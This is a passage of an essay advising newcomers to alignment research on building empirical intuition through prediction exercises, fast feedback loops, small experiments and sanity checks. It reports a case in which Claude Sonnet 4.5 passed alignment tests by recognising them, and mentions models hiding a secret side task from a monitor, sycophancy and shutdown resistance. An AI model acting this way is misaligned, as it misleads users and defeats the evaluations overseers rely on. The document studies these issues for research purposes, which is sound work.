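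TASTE measures how much researchers agree, but nobody carried out the proposals, so the confident researchers could all be wrong. The low initial figure may also exaggerate the disagreement, because one AI system wrote all the proposals and had already filtered out its weaker ones. Experts who can't rank three decent proposals might still spot a hopeless one immediately.

Baig and colleagues also recorded the discussions and sorted the disagreements by cause. In 23% of cases, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. In 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and tractability differently. One researcher had misread the proposal in 17%, and one was unaware of relevant earlier work in only 9%. More reading would resolve the disagreements in that 9% and perhaps some of those about facts. But many of the differing expectations concern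 experiments that nobody has run, so reading can't settle them yet.

These studies cast some doubt on the claim that newcomers acquire good instincts by running experiments. The experts in them had presumably run far more experiments than any newcomer, yet they either predicted other people's results about as well as chance or disagreed about what was promising. Perhaps their instincts work only on their own projects. A researcher in the middle of a project has seen the last twenty results and knows which parts of the setup are fragile, and a one-page summary of someone else's idea contains none of this. Or perhaps experienced people overrate their own judgement, as psychologists have found in fields where feedback is slow or unreliable. These studies can't distinguish between the two explanations, but I expect both are partly true.

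### What changed when models practised on outcomes

Wen and colleagues also tested whether language models could predict which of two new ideas would work better. Strong general models of the time, such as OpenAI's o3, did no better than random guessing, even when they could look up related papers. They had been trained on far more of the literature than any person could read, but that training hadn't given them this ability.

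Wen and colleagues then trained GPT-4.1 further on 6,000 pairs of ideas labelled with the winner, and combined it with a tool for finding papers. The system got 64.4% of the NLP questions right, compared with 48.9% for the human experts. On the full test set of 1,585 pairs, it got 77% right. The answers couldn't have been in GPT-4.1's original training data, because all the test pairs came from papers published after that data ended.

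The system also got 63.6% (21 out of 33) right on a set of unpublished ideas that researchers had carried out. Someone guessing at random would do at least that well about one time in twelve, so this is weak evidence by itself. Wen and colleagues also looked for shortcuts, such as favouring whichever idea sounded more complicated. Accuracy fell somewhat when such a shortcut would have led to the wrong answer, but usually stayed well above chance. They don't rule out that the system relies on some superficial feature they failed to find.

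Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, obtained a similar result with much smaller models. They collected 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, which rank methods by their scores on a benchmark, and kept 869 for testing. They showed each model every pair in both orders and counted it as correct only if the model was right both times, so random guessing would score 25%. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored between 20% and 25% before training and 77.1% afterwards. GPT-5, a far larger model without the special training, scored 61.1%.

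But GPT-5's score suggests that a model can pick up a good deal without practising on labelled pairs. Many of these leaderboard results were old, though, and GPT-5 may simply have remembered some of them. The small model also had an advantage, because the test pairs came from the same leaderboards as its training pairs, so it could learn which families of methods tended to do well there. On 705 pairs from other areas, such as speech synthesis and molecular chemistry, its score dropped to 45.7%, about the same as GPT-5's. That is still well above 25%, so some of the skill carried over.

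Mule and colleagues also tried teaching a small model with explanations. They had GPT-5 write out its reasoning about pairs of ideas, kept only the cases where it had picked the right winner, and trained the small model to produce similar reasoning. After 2,738 such examples, the small model scored 25.5%, no better than chance. They then rewarded it for making correct predictions on other pairs, and its score rose to 68.9%. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the second stage also used more pairs. But after the first stage, the model resembled a newcomer who can reproduce the arguments in a hundred posts and has never had to predict a result.

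The most accurate of these small models gave no reasons. One that had to give reasons gradually shortened them, and sometimes justified its choice by calling an idea "more recent" when the descriptions included no dates. Its predictions were much better than its explanations. This resembles tacit knowledge, except that the model acquired it entirely from text. Collins was right that experts can't write down everything they know, but someone might still learn an unwritten skill from written material, because a large enough collection of descriptions and outcomes can contain patterns that none of its authors stated.

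Predictions outside AI have gone less well. On *SciPredict*, a set of 405 questions about the outcomes of recent experiments in physics, biology and chemistry, language models scored 14% to 26% and human experts scored about 20%. These figures aren't comparable with the others, because the questions weren't simple choices between two ideas, but they are a reason not to assume that models now generally predict experiments better than scientists do.

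### What ordinary reading lacks

The claim that reading can't supply empirical instincts is therefore too strong. A model trained on text alone outpredicted 25 experts, at least on one narrow kind of question. But its training included practice that most readers don't get. It had to make each prediction before receiving the answer, it got feedback each time, and its examples included ideas that failed as well as ideas that worked. A newcomer who reads posts on the Alignment Forum gets little of this. An argument about how a future AI system might behave often has no result to check, and when a post does report an experiment, the result is usually in the title or the first paragraph.

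This explanation fits the results, but nobody has tested its parts separately. For instance, Wen and colleagues didn't train a model on only the winning ideas to find out how much the losing ones contributed. The losing ideas had also all made it into a paper or onto a leaderboard, so outright failures, such as ideas that researchers abandon after two bad weeks, are still missing.

None of these studies trained human beings, so their results also may not apply to newcomers. Someone who spent five minutes on each of Wen and colleagues' 6,000 training pairs would need 500 hours, about as long as a full-time MATS programme. People often learn from far fewer examples than models need, so 200 pairs might be enough, though people might lose interest before learning anything. Testing this would require randomly assigning newcomers to spend the same number of hours on ordinary reading, reading with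 predictions, or running small experiments. All of them would then predict the results of new experiments and attempt a short project of their own.

The project would matter because the studies measured only a small part of what a researcher needs. Researchers also have to notice when a probe has learned to detect the word "not", and decide what to run after an experiment fails. A model could score 77% at choosing between two finished ideas and be useless at these other tasks. Some of these other abilities may also be easier to learn. Several people told Rudolf that junior researchers often read too much into their results, but that many stop after one round of peer review.

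### Predicting a paper before reading it

Rudolf and Nanda both recommend a way of reading that adds some of the missing practice. The reader starts with only the part of a paper that explains the question and writes down what experiment they would run to answer it. They then read the method and write down the results they expect before looking at the actual ones. Nanda also suggests guessing the paper's limitations in advance and asking why its authors made the choices they did. It helps if a friend picks the paper and removes the abstract, which would otherwise reveal the answer.

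The subliminal learning experiments would make a good exercise. A reader who knows only that a student model was trained on its teacher's number sequences can estimate how likely it is that the student will come to prefer owls, that the effect will survive filtering of the data, and that it will still occur when teacher and student have different base models. Someone who gives the last of these a 90% chance will find out that they were badly wrong, which they would not have noticed if they had read the paper without guessing first.

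Newcomers can score their predictions if they write them down as probabilities. A common method is to take the difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if not) and square it, so lower scores are better. A 90% prediction scores 0.01 if it comes true and 0.81 if it doesn't, while a 50% prediction always scores 0.25. A newcomer who averages above 0.25 over fifty predictions would have scored better by answering 50% every time, which is useful to know about their instincts.

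Predicting whether a paper's new method beat the older ones is too easy to be worthwhile, because papers nearly always report that it did. Better questions are how large the improvement was, or which of two older methods did better, since the authors had less reason to favour either of those. Attempts to replicate earlier work are also useful to predict because more of them fail. Nanda suggests a similar exercise for newcomers who have a mentor, which is to guess the mentor's answer before asking a question and then find out why if they were wrong.

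The exercise probably helps least with judging difficulty. Papers seldom mention that the data took six weeks to clean or that the first three versions of the code had a bug, so a reader usually has nothing to check an estimate against.

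## Fast feedback loops

Someone who predicts a paper's results before reading them finds out within minutes whether they were right. Mentors recommend small, quick experiments because they also give fast feedback. A newcomer who tests a belief every day can correct far more mistakes in a year than one who tests a belief every three months.

A feedback loop is the cycle of forming a belief, testing it, seeing the result and revising the belief. Suppose a newcomer believes that a chatbot gives riskier medical advice to users who say they are doctors. She writes 50 questions in two versions, with and without that claim, and compares the replies. If she finds no difference, she drops the belief or narrows it, and she can test another one the next morning. The length of the loop includes all four steps, so a 20-minute experiment has a week-long loop if she only looks at the output before her weekly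 meeting. If the result contradicts her belief and she doesn't revise it, she hasn't completed the loop.

### Speed and quality

Experiments that give quick results often reveal less about the question being studied. Asking a model whether it would resist being shut down takes ten seconds, but the reply mostly shows how the model has learned to talk about itself. Testing the model in a realistic scenario where it could resist gives better evidence, but the scenario takes days to write.

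Speed can make up for poor quality to some extent. Suppose one experiment takes a week and gives the right answer 80% of the time, while a quick one takes ten minutes and gives the right answer 60% of the time. Someone who runs 17 of the quick experiments and goes with the majority will also be right 80% of the time, after less than three hours. But this only works if the quick experiments go wrong independently. If all 17 rely on the same badly worded question, they will tend to be wrong together, and running more of them will barely improve accuracy.

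In *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), interpretability researcher Chris Olah points out that truly testing a research idea often takes months, so researchers get feedback on only a few of their ideas each year. To learn which problems to work on, he suggests collecting feedback that takes less time to get. For example, when someone else publishes an idea that a researcher also had, the researcher can compare the result with what they expected. Olah accepts that such feedback is usually worse than what one learns from carrying out the idea oneself, but there can be orders of magnitude more of it.

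A mentor's opinions are another easy source of feedback, but they aren't independent, since they all come from the same person. Olah quotes Christian Szegedy, another AI researcher, who thinks most of his research errors came from listening to criticism by mentors he respected. Olah sees a lot of truth in this but warns of survivorship bias, because people who ignored their mentors and failed are less likely to be giving advice.

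### Testing first what is likely to fail

In *Research as a stochastic decision process* (2018), the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt gives a more exact argument for speed. He used to begin each project with its easiest parts, then discover a fundamental obstacle in the hard part and have to throw away the whole plan, including the parts he had finished. His rule is to reduce uncertainty at the fastest possible rate, which in practice means starting with the part that has the highest chance of failing per unit of time. That isn't always the part that seems hardest, because a part can seem hard merely because it takes a long time.

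Suppose a project has two steps and needs both. Step A is building a large dataset, which takes 10 days and succeeds 90% of the time. Step B is checking with a few handwritten prompts that the model shows the behaviour at all, which takes one day and succeeds half the time. If either step fails, the researcher gives up the project. The average time it takes depends on the order:

- A first: 10 + 0.9 × 1 = 10.9 days
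- B first: 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 days

The project succeeds 45% of the time in either order (0.9 × 0.5), so all the time saved comes from abandoning doomed projects sooner. In 240 working days, a researcher who always starts with B can attempt 40 such projects and complete 18, while one who always starts with A can attempt 22 and complete about 10.

In general, if a step takes time *t* and has a chance *p* of success, starting with A takes *t*_A + *p*_A*t*_B on average, and starting with B takes *t*_B + *p*_B*t*_A. So A should go first only if (1 − *p*_A)/*t*_A is larger than (1 − *p*_B)/*t*_B. In the example, these ratios are 0.01 per day for A and 0.5 per day for B. When there are many steps and they are independent, sorting them by this ratio, from largest to smallest, always gives the best order, although Steinhardt thought a researcher would have to compare every possible order.

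This calculation assumes that the researcher learns whether a step has failed only at the end of it. Steinhardt's preferred version assumes that failure can show up at any moment, which makes the rate ln(1/*p*)/*t*. That comes to about 0.01 per day for A and 0.69 for B, so B still goes first. The two versions disagree only in close cases. Steinhardt's example pairs an easy task that takes 30 minutes and succeeds 90% of the time with a hard one that takes four hours and succeeds 40% of the time. The easy task goes first under the first version but second under the other. By the first version's calculation, though, the wrong order adds only six minutes on average, which is too little to worry about.

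Rough guesses at these probabilities are often enough, which helps newcomers because they lack the instinct for judging difficulty. Steinhardt admits that his numbers are made up, and that in practice he only sorts tasks into rough classes by their chance of success. In the example, A takes ten times as long as B, so B should go first as long as B's chance of failing is above 1%. A newcomer who guesses 50% when the truth is 5% will still choose the right order. Times are easier to learn to estimate. Steinhardt recommends predicting how long each task will take and logging how long it took, and says that people can improve within a few weeks.

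Quick checks can save even more time than doing the parts in a good order. Suppose A also fails half the time, but reading a sample of the data for half a day would reveal this. Doing B, then the check, then the rest of the project takes 1 + 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 10) = 3.75 days on average, compared with 6 without the check. If A succeeds 90% of the time, the same check saves only a quarter of a day. So the parts in real doubt are worth checking, but checking everything delays the work.

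Steinhardt also recommends temporarily replacing a difficult component with a cheat, such as answers supplied by hand. Suppose a newcomer wants to build a detector for false statements and have a second model correct the ones it flags. Before building the detector, they can label the false statements themselves and pass those to the second model. If the corrections are poor even with perfect labels, the project won't work with a real detector either.

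Steinhardt reports that he made little progress for over a year before adopting this approach, and afterwards completed a project every four months on average. He says other changes also contributed, so it's unclear from his record how much the approach helped. The arithmetic is better evidence, although it applies only when a failed step ends the project. Researchers can often change the question instead and keep some of the work from the early steps.

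### How Perez and Nanda apply the idea

Ethan Perez, who works at Anthropic and supervises many junior researchers, bases much of his advice on Steinhardt's rule. Perez's *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (2024) lists what his strong collaborators do and gives each item a rough weight. Getting ideas to work quickly counts for 70%, with 45% for implementing an idea quickly and 25% for being able to get it to work. Setting the project's direction counts for 20%, communication for 5%, and everything else for the remaining 5%. A collaborator is doing really well if they discuss an idea with Perez one day and tell him the next day whether it worked.

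Perez limits these weights to highly experimental work on language models and excludes interpretability. He also gives execution more weight for junior collaborators because he often chooses the direction for them. A newcomer working alone has nobody to do that, and could spend a year quickly implementing ideas that aren't worth implementing. Perez doesn't think speed requires special talent. He was bad at it about six months into doing research, and expects most people to become good or great on his criteria after 6 to 18 months of trying.

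Perez wants experiments that researchers run often to take at most about 16 hours. Researchers can then start one in the evening, look at the results in the morning, and spend the day deciding what to run next and implementing it. A 20-hour run started at 5 pm finishes at 1 pm the next day, which leaves only the afternoon for that work. If the next experiment isn't ready by evening, the loop takes two days, so making a run a quarter longer can halve the number of results.

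He shortens runs partly by testing a model on 300 to 1,000 examples instead of a full dataset, which makes the results somewhat less accurate. If a model misbehaves about half the time, 300 examples are enough to measure the rate to within about 6 percentage points, and 1,000 to within about 3. Either is enough to detect a new training method that halves the rate, but not one that lowers it by 2 points. He also recommends smaller models and has a set sequence of quick tests to try before any training. He notes that sending a language model a single message from a phone can sometimes settle a question.

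One commenter on Perez's guide doubts that Steinhardt's method suits deep learning. The commenter thinks researchers should try many distinct approaches quickly, because experiments can hardly ever refute an abstract idea and failing to get one idea to work teaches little that generalises. Steinhardt agrees that a failed experiment teaches little by itself, since it may have tested only 0.1% of the ways to carry out the idea, but he would ask why it failed. He once spent months on different approaches to a problem before realising that they were all failing for the same reason, which he could have worked out from the data he had after two weeks. Newcomers should probably side with Steinhardt here, because someone who moves on without an explanation gets feedback quickly but learns very little from it.

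Nanda applies the idea to learning. He sorts the skills of interpretability research by how soon someone practising them finds out how well they did:

| Feedback arrives within | Skills |
|---|---|
| Minutes to hours | Writing, running and debugging experiments; interpreting a single result |
| Days | Understanding the field's concepts; exploring without getting stuck; writing up results |
| Weeks | Choosing the next experiment; knowing when to drop a direction; spotting bad ideas without trying them |
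| Months | Coming up with good research ideas |

Nanda advises newcomers to learn these skills roughly from top to bottom and to "cheat" when they need a skill they don't have yet. For instance, someone who can't choose a good problem can extend a published paper or ask a mentor for a problem. In *My Research Process*, he tells newcomers not to blame themselves if their strategic judgement develops more slowly than their skill with experiments.

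He is just as impatient about individual experiments. A newcomer exploring a problem should change approach after two hours without learning anything, and can reasonably choose another problem after two or three dead ends. Before any experiment that takes longer than 30 minutes, they should stop and ask whether something else would tell them more, sooner. (He also warns against switching so often that they never learn to get themselves unstuck.)

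The order in the table has a drawback. Nanda notes that even the fast skills have parts that people learn slowly, such as finding a subtle bug or noticing that a result doesn't support the claim. A newcomer may therefore learn to produce results long before learning which ones to believe. For example, the probe that was meant to detect false statements but detected the word "not" would have given its builder quick and very encouraging feedback.

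### When practice produces sound intuition

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) examines when experience makes people's hunches reliable. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how often intuitive judgement goes wrong, while Gary Klein had studied experts whose intuition worked, such as fire commanders who sense that a building is about to collapse. They expected to disagree but found that they mostly agreed.

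Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that people develop sound intuition only under two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that the available cues predict what happens, and people must be able to learn those cues through prolonged practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Nurses in intensive care units for newborns work under both conditions. Some could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it. At first they couldn't say how, but researchers who questioned them about specific cases found a set of cues, some not yet in the medical literature.

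Long-range political forecasting does not meet the first condition. The psychologist Philip Tetlock followed experts' forecasts for many years and found them no more accurate than those of ordinary newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein think such events are too complex to predict, so no amount of practice would help. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, say that experience gives accurate feedback only if the task is predictable.

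Some environments are worse than unpredictable because people learn the wrong lesson from them. Kahneman and Klein describe an early 20th-century physician who often sensed which patients on a ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, which infected them. The feedback always confirmed his hunches, so more practice could only have made him more confident in them.

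People can't feel the difference between a skilled hunch and a worthless one, according to Kahneman and Klein, so confidence is a poor guide. Expertise also varies between tasks within the same job, so an auditor may judge accounts receivable very well and signs of fraud badly. Research as a whole is probably a hard place to learn. Rudolf, in *A Model of Research Skill*, suspects that its feedback is worse than that of programming or running a startup.

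### Which alignment questions meet the conditions

Everyday questions about current models, such as whether a prompt change will make the model refuse more often or whether the training code has a bug, meet both conditions fairly well. Similar causes usually have similar effects, and a newcomer can get the answer within a day. Someone who asks such questions daily for six months should develop decent hunches about them, although a new generation of models may make some of those hunches outdated.

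Tests of safeguards are harder to learn from, because failures are much clearer than successes. If someone gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent despite its filter, the defenders know at once that the filter is flawed. If nobody manages it for a month, the filter may be strong, or the attackers may not have thought of an attack that works.

Quick, clear feedback can be wrong about whether a model behaves well outside tests. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Nanda's team, describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour dropped to 0% on Anthropic's usual alignment tests. But the model had become much better at recognising tests, and it was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Anthropic's researchers measured how its internal activity differed between prompts about being in a test and prompts about talking to a real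 user. When they subtracted that difference from its internal activity and ran the tests again, it showed misaligned behaviour about 8% of the time. Running the original tests faster wouldn't have helped, because the testing itself produced the good behaviour, and anyone relying on them would have become more confident with each one.

Feedback on the choice of a research direction is slow, sparse and hard to interpret. A project can fail because the idea was bad, because the researchers made mistakes, or because a better model made the question irrelevant. This may be why the experts in the studies of research proposals did so badly, since they had probably seldom learned what happened to the proposals they judged.

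Nobody gets feedback yet on whether a system far more capable than people would try to take control from them. An experimenter's gut feeling about this deserves no more trust than a well-read newcomer's, even if the experimenter has trained a thousand models. Kahneman and Klein's conditions don't count against explicit arguments, though. Others can check each step of an argument that a capable planner would resist shutdown, whereas they can only judge a hunch by the person's record.

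### The objection that fast loops favour what is easy to measure

Researchers who choose questions because they can be answered quickly may neglect those that can't, including most of the questions about future systems that first drew many newcomers to alignment. Some critics think this preference has made the field as a whole drift towards easy problems. A newcomer could pick up the preference early by spending their first year on experiments that give results overnight.

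Nanda's own team ran into this danger when it spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into many simpler components, ideally with one recognisable concept each. The team could easily measure how accurately the components reproduced the original activity, and it found designs that did better, but nobody knew what the improvement meant. A perfect score would have been wonderful but was unrealistic, and the team couldn't tell from the score how much error was acceptable. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from December 2025, Nanda says he doesn't think he learned much in the first half of that year.

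The team learned more once it tried to use the tool for something. It had predicted, for example, that probes built from these components would hold up better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. The components were useful for suggesting explanations that nobody had thought of. So the team kept its feedback loops fast but changed what it measured. It now validates its work with proxy tasks, which are objective tasks on today's models that stand in for a goal nobody can test yet. The researchers judge a proxy task by asking whether success on it would make them believe they were closer to the goal.

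This doesn't fully answer the critics. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a mostly favourable review, warns that the harder researchers optimise a proxy task, the further it is likely to drift from the goal. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that researchers can't pursue understanding and a metric side by side, because the metric comes to take priority. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* doubts that important science comes from planning for impact at all. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories, especially before developing them.

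Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest steps. Nanda's team lets people follow their curiosity for a limited period, aiming for two weeks, and then looks for an objective task to check whether they have found anything true and useful. Two weeks would have been far too short for Darwin, but it's more reasonable for a newcomer, who can't yet tell a deep question from a dead end and will learn more from finishing several short investigations than from persisting with one.

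Nanda's main reply to the worry about future systems is that better models let researchers study more questions by experiment, a change Chan also noticed. For example, researchers couldn't have tested ways to stop a model from recognising tests when models hardly ever recognised them. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, Nanda suggested that confidence in one generation of models might help justify confidence in the next, then added, "Or maybe not. I don't know".

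The Sonnet 4.5 tests are a reason for both hope and caution. They had seemed informative on earlier models and then misled people about a more capable one, but researchers noticed the problem and partly repaired them. People can test whether lessons carry over from one generation of models to the next. A newcomer who finds a behaviour in today's models can write down how often they expect it to appear in the next release, then check when that release comes out. This loop takes months, which is far too slow for learning to debug code, but it bears more directly on future systems than most overnight experiments do. It still can't show what would happen with a system capable enough to hide its behaviour from every test.

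## Small early experiments

Newcomers can test many beliefs about current models in an afternoon, and mentors usually tell them to start with those. A small experiment addresses one question, takes hours or days, needs little computing power and is usually cheap. By early 2026 BlueDot Impact had spent a little over $50,000 on 77 "rapid grants", an average of about $650 each, mostly to people on its courses. Most paid for computing or access to models, typically a few hundred dollars at a time.

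A test counts as an experiment only if some possible result would show that the person running it is wrong. If someone who thinks chatbots flatter people shows one a poem until it gushes, she has only found an example. To turn this into an experiment, she could submit the same poem as her own and as a stranger's, after deciding that equal praise would count against her view. In *Common advice #3*, Chan calls making beliefs "pay rent" the most important skill in empirical research. The phrase comes from LessWrong and means that a belief should lead someone to expect some observations and not others. It's best to write down the expected result before running the experiment, because nearly any result can seem to fit afterwards.

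### Perez's sequence

In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, Perez describes the fixed sequence of steps he follows to try out new ideas when he wants a model to do something, such as write test questions or attack another model. The later steps generally take more work, and he tells people to skip a step only if they have a very strong reason.

Suppose a newcomer wants a model to write realistic scenarios in which an AI assistant has a chance to deceive its user. She would go through these steps:

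1. **Chat.** She sends 10 to 100 messages to several models in an ordinary chat window. She reads the replies and rewrites her prompt to prevent the mistakes she sees. If every scenario features a villainous boss, for example, she asks for ordinary workplaces.
2. **Prompts with examples.** She writes between one and ten ideal scenarios herself and puts them in the prompt. If that helps, she looks for an existing collection and adds as many examples as the model can take in at once. Researchers call this few-shot prompting.
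3. **Best-of-N sampling.** She has the model write N scenarios and uses an automatic scorer to pick the best. The scorer can be another model with suitable instructions, or a preference model, which developers train to predict which of two replies people would prefer.
4. **Fine-tuning.** She trains the model further on good scenarios, which changes the model itself. She now has to choose settings such as the learning rate (how far each update moves the model) and the number of passes through the data.
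5. **Reinforcement learning.** The model writes scenarios, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. Perez generally treats this as a last resort because the runs take longer and the code is more complicated.

Best-of-N sampling can greatly improve results without any training. If 10% of the model's scenarios are good, a batch of eight has about a 57% chance (1 − 0.9⁸) of containing at least one good scenario, and a batch of 100 almost certainly contains one. Perez calls eight "alright" and 100 "great". The method helps only if the scorer can recognise a good scenario.

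Picking the highest-scoring of 100 scenarios also previews reinforcement learning, because the winners are roughly the kind that training would encourage. If the winners are just the longest scenarios, the scorer is rewarding length, and the newcomer can find this out in an hour instead of after several days of training.

A newcomer who fine-tunes a model on questions with two possible answers can quickly check whether it does better than guessing. A model that gives each answer a 50% chance has a loss of −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. If the fine-tuned model has a higher loss on examples it hasn't seen, it is doing worse than guessing by this measure. Perez recommends looking at accuracy too, because the loss sometimes gets worse while accuracy improves.

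The sequence is better at showing that something is easy than that it is impossible. A model that fails with every prompt may still learn the task from fine-tuning. Prompting also can't answer questions about training itself. The fellows who discovered subliminal learning had to train a student model on numbers its teacher had generated, because they were studying the effects of that training.

### Toy cases and stand-ins

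Chan has two techniques for making an experiment smaller. One is to build a toy case, the simplest setting in which an idea ought to work, like the made-up tasks he wishes he had given his tree-shaped networks. The other, which he shares with Steinhardt, is to replace the difficult parts with stand-ins.

He illustrates stand-ins with debate, a proposed safety technique in which two AI models argue opposite sides of a question and a judge decides between them. Debate is meant to let a judge supervise models that know more than the judge does. Before building this, a researcher can have two people argue in place of the models. If the judge can't pick out the right answer, the technique probably won't work with models that argue less well than people. Chan says the human result is probably a weak upper bound on how well the technique would do. A researcher who plans to fine-tune a debating model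 can also first try carefully prompting an existing one.

Collaborators also help here. Chan finds it much harder to think of obvious tests for his own ideas than for other people's, and says a good collaborator regularly saves him hours of tedious work.

Scott Emmons, another AI researcher, objected to the advice about toy cases in a comment on Chan's post. In deep learning, he wrote, improvements on toy examples often don't carry over to real ones. In his experience, many published reinforcement learning methods don't work, because the researchers tried them only on toy problems or left out the harder problems on which the methods failed. For mainly empirical ideas, such as a change to a neural network's design, he recommended spending "basically zero time" on toy experiments and testing the ideas on tasks as varied and complex as possible.

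Emmons still wants the experiments to be simple. A simple experiment takes less work but still uses a real model, for example by prompting a capable model instead of fine-tuning one, while a toy experiment uses a tiny or hard-coded model. He accepts that toy examples can make a concept clearer. Chan added a note to his post agreeing that results on toy examples aren't enough.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one idea in ten works on real models, and that a toy test passes 95% of the ideas that work and 60% of those that don't. An idea that passes has a 15% chance of working (0.095 ÷ 0.635), up from 10%, and an idea that fails has about a 1% chance. So a newcomer can use toy tests to discard ideas, but a pass is only weak evidence that an idea works. Even discarding is risky if the idea depends on abilities that only large models have, such as recognising that they are being tested.

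Nanda's recent advice supports Emmons. Nanda became known partly for working out how tiny models do arithmetic, but he no longer recommends such projects to newcomers. He thinks these models are so artificial that further findings about them are unlikely to apply to real ones. Anyone can now send questions to a capable model for a few dollars, so a newcomer studying how models behave will rarely save much by using a tiny one.

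### Sanity checks

Small experiments go wrong as easily as large ones, so they need the quick sanity checks that Chan now recommends most often. *My most common advice for junior researchers* includes one that takes about five minutes. Suppose a researcher gives models a secret side task and finds that a monitor usually catches the weaker ones, she thinks because they mention the task openly. She can search their outputs for phrases such as "hidden task" and compare how often the monitor catches outputs with and without them. If it catches 90% of the outputs that contain such a phrase and 88% of those that don't, she needs another explanation.

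Chan also wants researchers to know basic statistics about their data, such as how long a model reasons before answering. If the model can use tools like a search engine, they should know how often it calls them and how often the calls succeed. He has seen many experiments where the tools were broken or the model couldn't use them. When he helped teach an introductory AI class, students brought him faulty programs for finding the shortest route through a network. Working through the program by hand on a four-point network would have caught about half of the bugs.

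Ehud Reiter, who works on language technology, gives similar advice in *Do a sanity check on your experiments* (2025). He recommends spending an hour or two looking through some of the data, model output and scores for anything strange. He says that many datasets contain errors, and that people usually don't report them publicly or fix them unless the dataset is very well known. A newcomer therefore can't assume that earlier users have checked the data.

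These checks should be routine, because people rarely notice insufficient scepticism, which "just feels like doing research" (Nanda, *My Research Process*).

A researcher can spend too long on checks. Chan describes starting a five-minute check and, three hours later, building a system in which an AI classifies every variable one could think of. Even spending half an hour having an AI score each output for mentions of the hidden task is probably premature if a text search would do. A newcomer who is nervous about being wrong could easily use checking as another way to put off a result.

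### From a forum post to a result

Suppose a newcomer reads a post arguing that models trained on human approval will learn to agree with people, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Raters tend to prefer replies that match their own opinions, so training rewards agreement even when the rater is mistaken. She finds the argument convincing and has read several others like it. This time she turns it into a question she can test in a day or two: does a model abandon correct answers when the user states a wrong opinion?

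A newcomer starts in a chat window with ten multiple-choice questions. She asks each one plainly, then asks it again in a new conversation, adding "I think the answer is B", where B is wrong. The model changes its answer on two of the questions. That proves very little, but it is enough to justify a proper experiment.

She then finds 300 questions with known answers, hard enough that the model should get most but not all of them right. She writes down that she expects accuracy to drop by about 10 points, and that no drop would count against the post. An AI system can write the script that sends both versions of every question. The 600 short requests probably cost a few dollars.

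The model gets 80% right without the opinion and 68% with it. To see how much of the 12-point fall could be chance, she works out the 95% margin of error:

1.96 × √(0.80 × 0.20 / 300 + 0.68 × 0.32 / 300) ≈ 0.07

The margin of error is about 7 points, so for questions like these the true fall is probably between 5 and 19 points. With only 30 questions, the same percentages would have had a margin of about 22 points. The true effect could then have been anything from a 34-point fall to a 10-point rise, so she couldn't have ruled out that the opinion made no difference.

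This formula treats the two sets of answers as if they came from different questions. Because she used the same 300 questions twice, she can get a more precise answer by counting the ones that changed. Suppose 42 answers went from right to wrong and 6 from wrong to right. The net loss is 36 answers, which is still 12 points, but the margin is now smaller:

1.96 × √(42 + 6 − 36² / 300) / 300 ≈ 0.04

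Before she trusts the result, she reads 20 of the 42 replies that went from right to wrong. Perhaps the model wrote "I can see why you'd pick B, but the answer is A" and her script recorded the first letter it found. If most of the 42 look like that, the effect is mainly a bug. She also sends the plain version of each question a second time, because models don't always give the same answer twice, so some of the changes may be random.

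If the result survives, she may conclude that this model gets fewer questions of this kind right when the user states a wrong answer in these words. She can't yet say that it was deferring to the user. Seeing B in the prompt might have drawn it towards B whoever suggested it, or any extra sentence might have distracted it. To separate these explanations, she could next add a sentence that mentions B without endorsing it, such as "Some quiz books print B as the answer to a similar question", and then try an unrelated sentence instead. If accuracy stays near 80% with both, deference becomes much more plausible. If mentioning B lowers it to 68% again, the user's opinion probably had little to do with it.

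She also hasn't tested the post's explanation that approval training causes the problem. Some developers release a model both before and after that training, so she could run her questions on both versions, after checking that the earlier one can follow the format. If the earlier version's accuracy also falls by 12 points, the post's prediction was correct for the wrong reason, at least for this model.

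In another version, the model would answer before the user disagrees. This fits the usual meaning of "abandon" better, because the original experiment gave the user's opinion before the model had answered. Each of these tests needs only a small change to the script, so she could run several in a day.

### Mini-projects and sprints

Nanda advises people new to interpretability to spend at most a month on the basics, then two to four weeks on a series of mini-projects lasting one to five days each. These projects are throwaway, so they don't have to be original or publishable. He warns newcomers not to get attached to their first one, because it was probably a bad choice.

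One kind of mini-project repeats a published result and extends it. For example, researchers have found that a single direction in a model's internal activity largely controls whether it refuses a request. Looking for this direction in a different model is fairly easy because a newcomer can reuse the original data. Looking for a direction that controls some other behaviour is harder. Another kind of mini-project is more open-ended. Researchers have trained models to keep a word secret, for example, and a newcomer can try as many ways as possible to discover it. Nanda wants people to do some open-ended projects because many newcomers feel uncomfortable without a plan. In his experience, researchers often spend more than half of a project working out what is going on.

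After each project, he tells newcomers to spend at least an hour reviewing what they tried, what worked, which mistakes they made and what they would do differently. That's a lot for a one-day project, but they are doing it to learn, and without a review they could easily make the same mistake in the next one.

Even before the mini-projects, Nanda suggests an exercise that takes a few hours, which is to make a small language model happier. The model is GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which can run on a laptop. It processes text in 12 layers, and between layers it represents each word or piece of a word as a list of 768 numbers. The newcomer has a larger model write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, runs them all through GPT-2 Small and records these numbers at a middle layer. She then averages them for each group and subtracts:

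*v* = average for happy prompts − average for sad prompts

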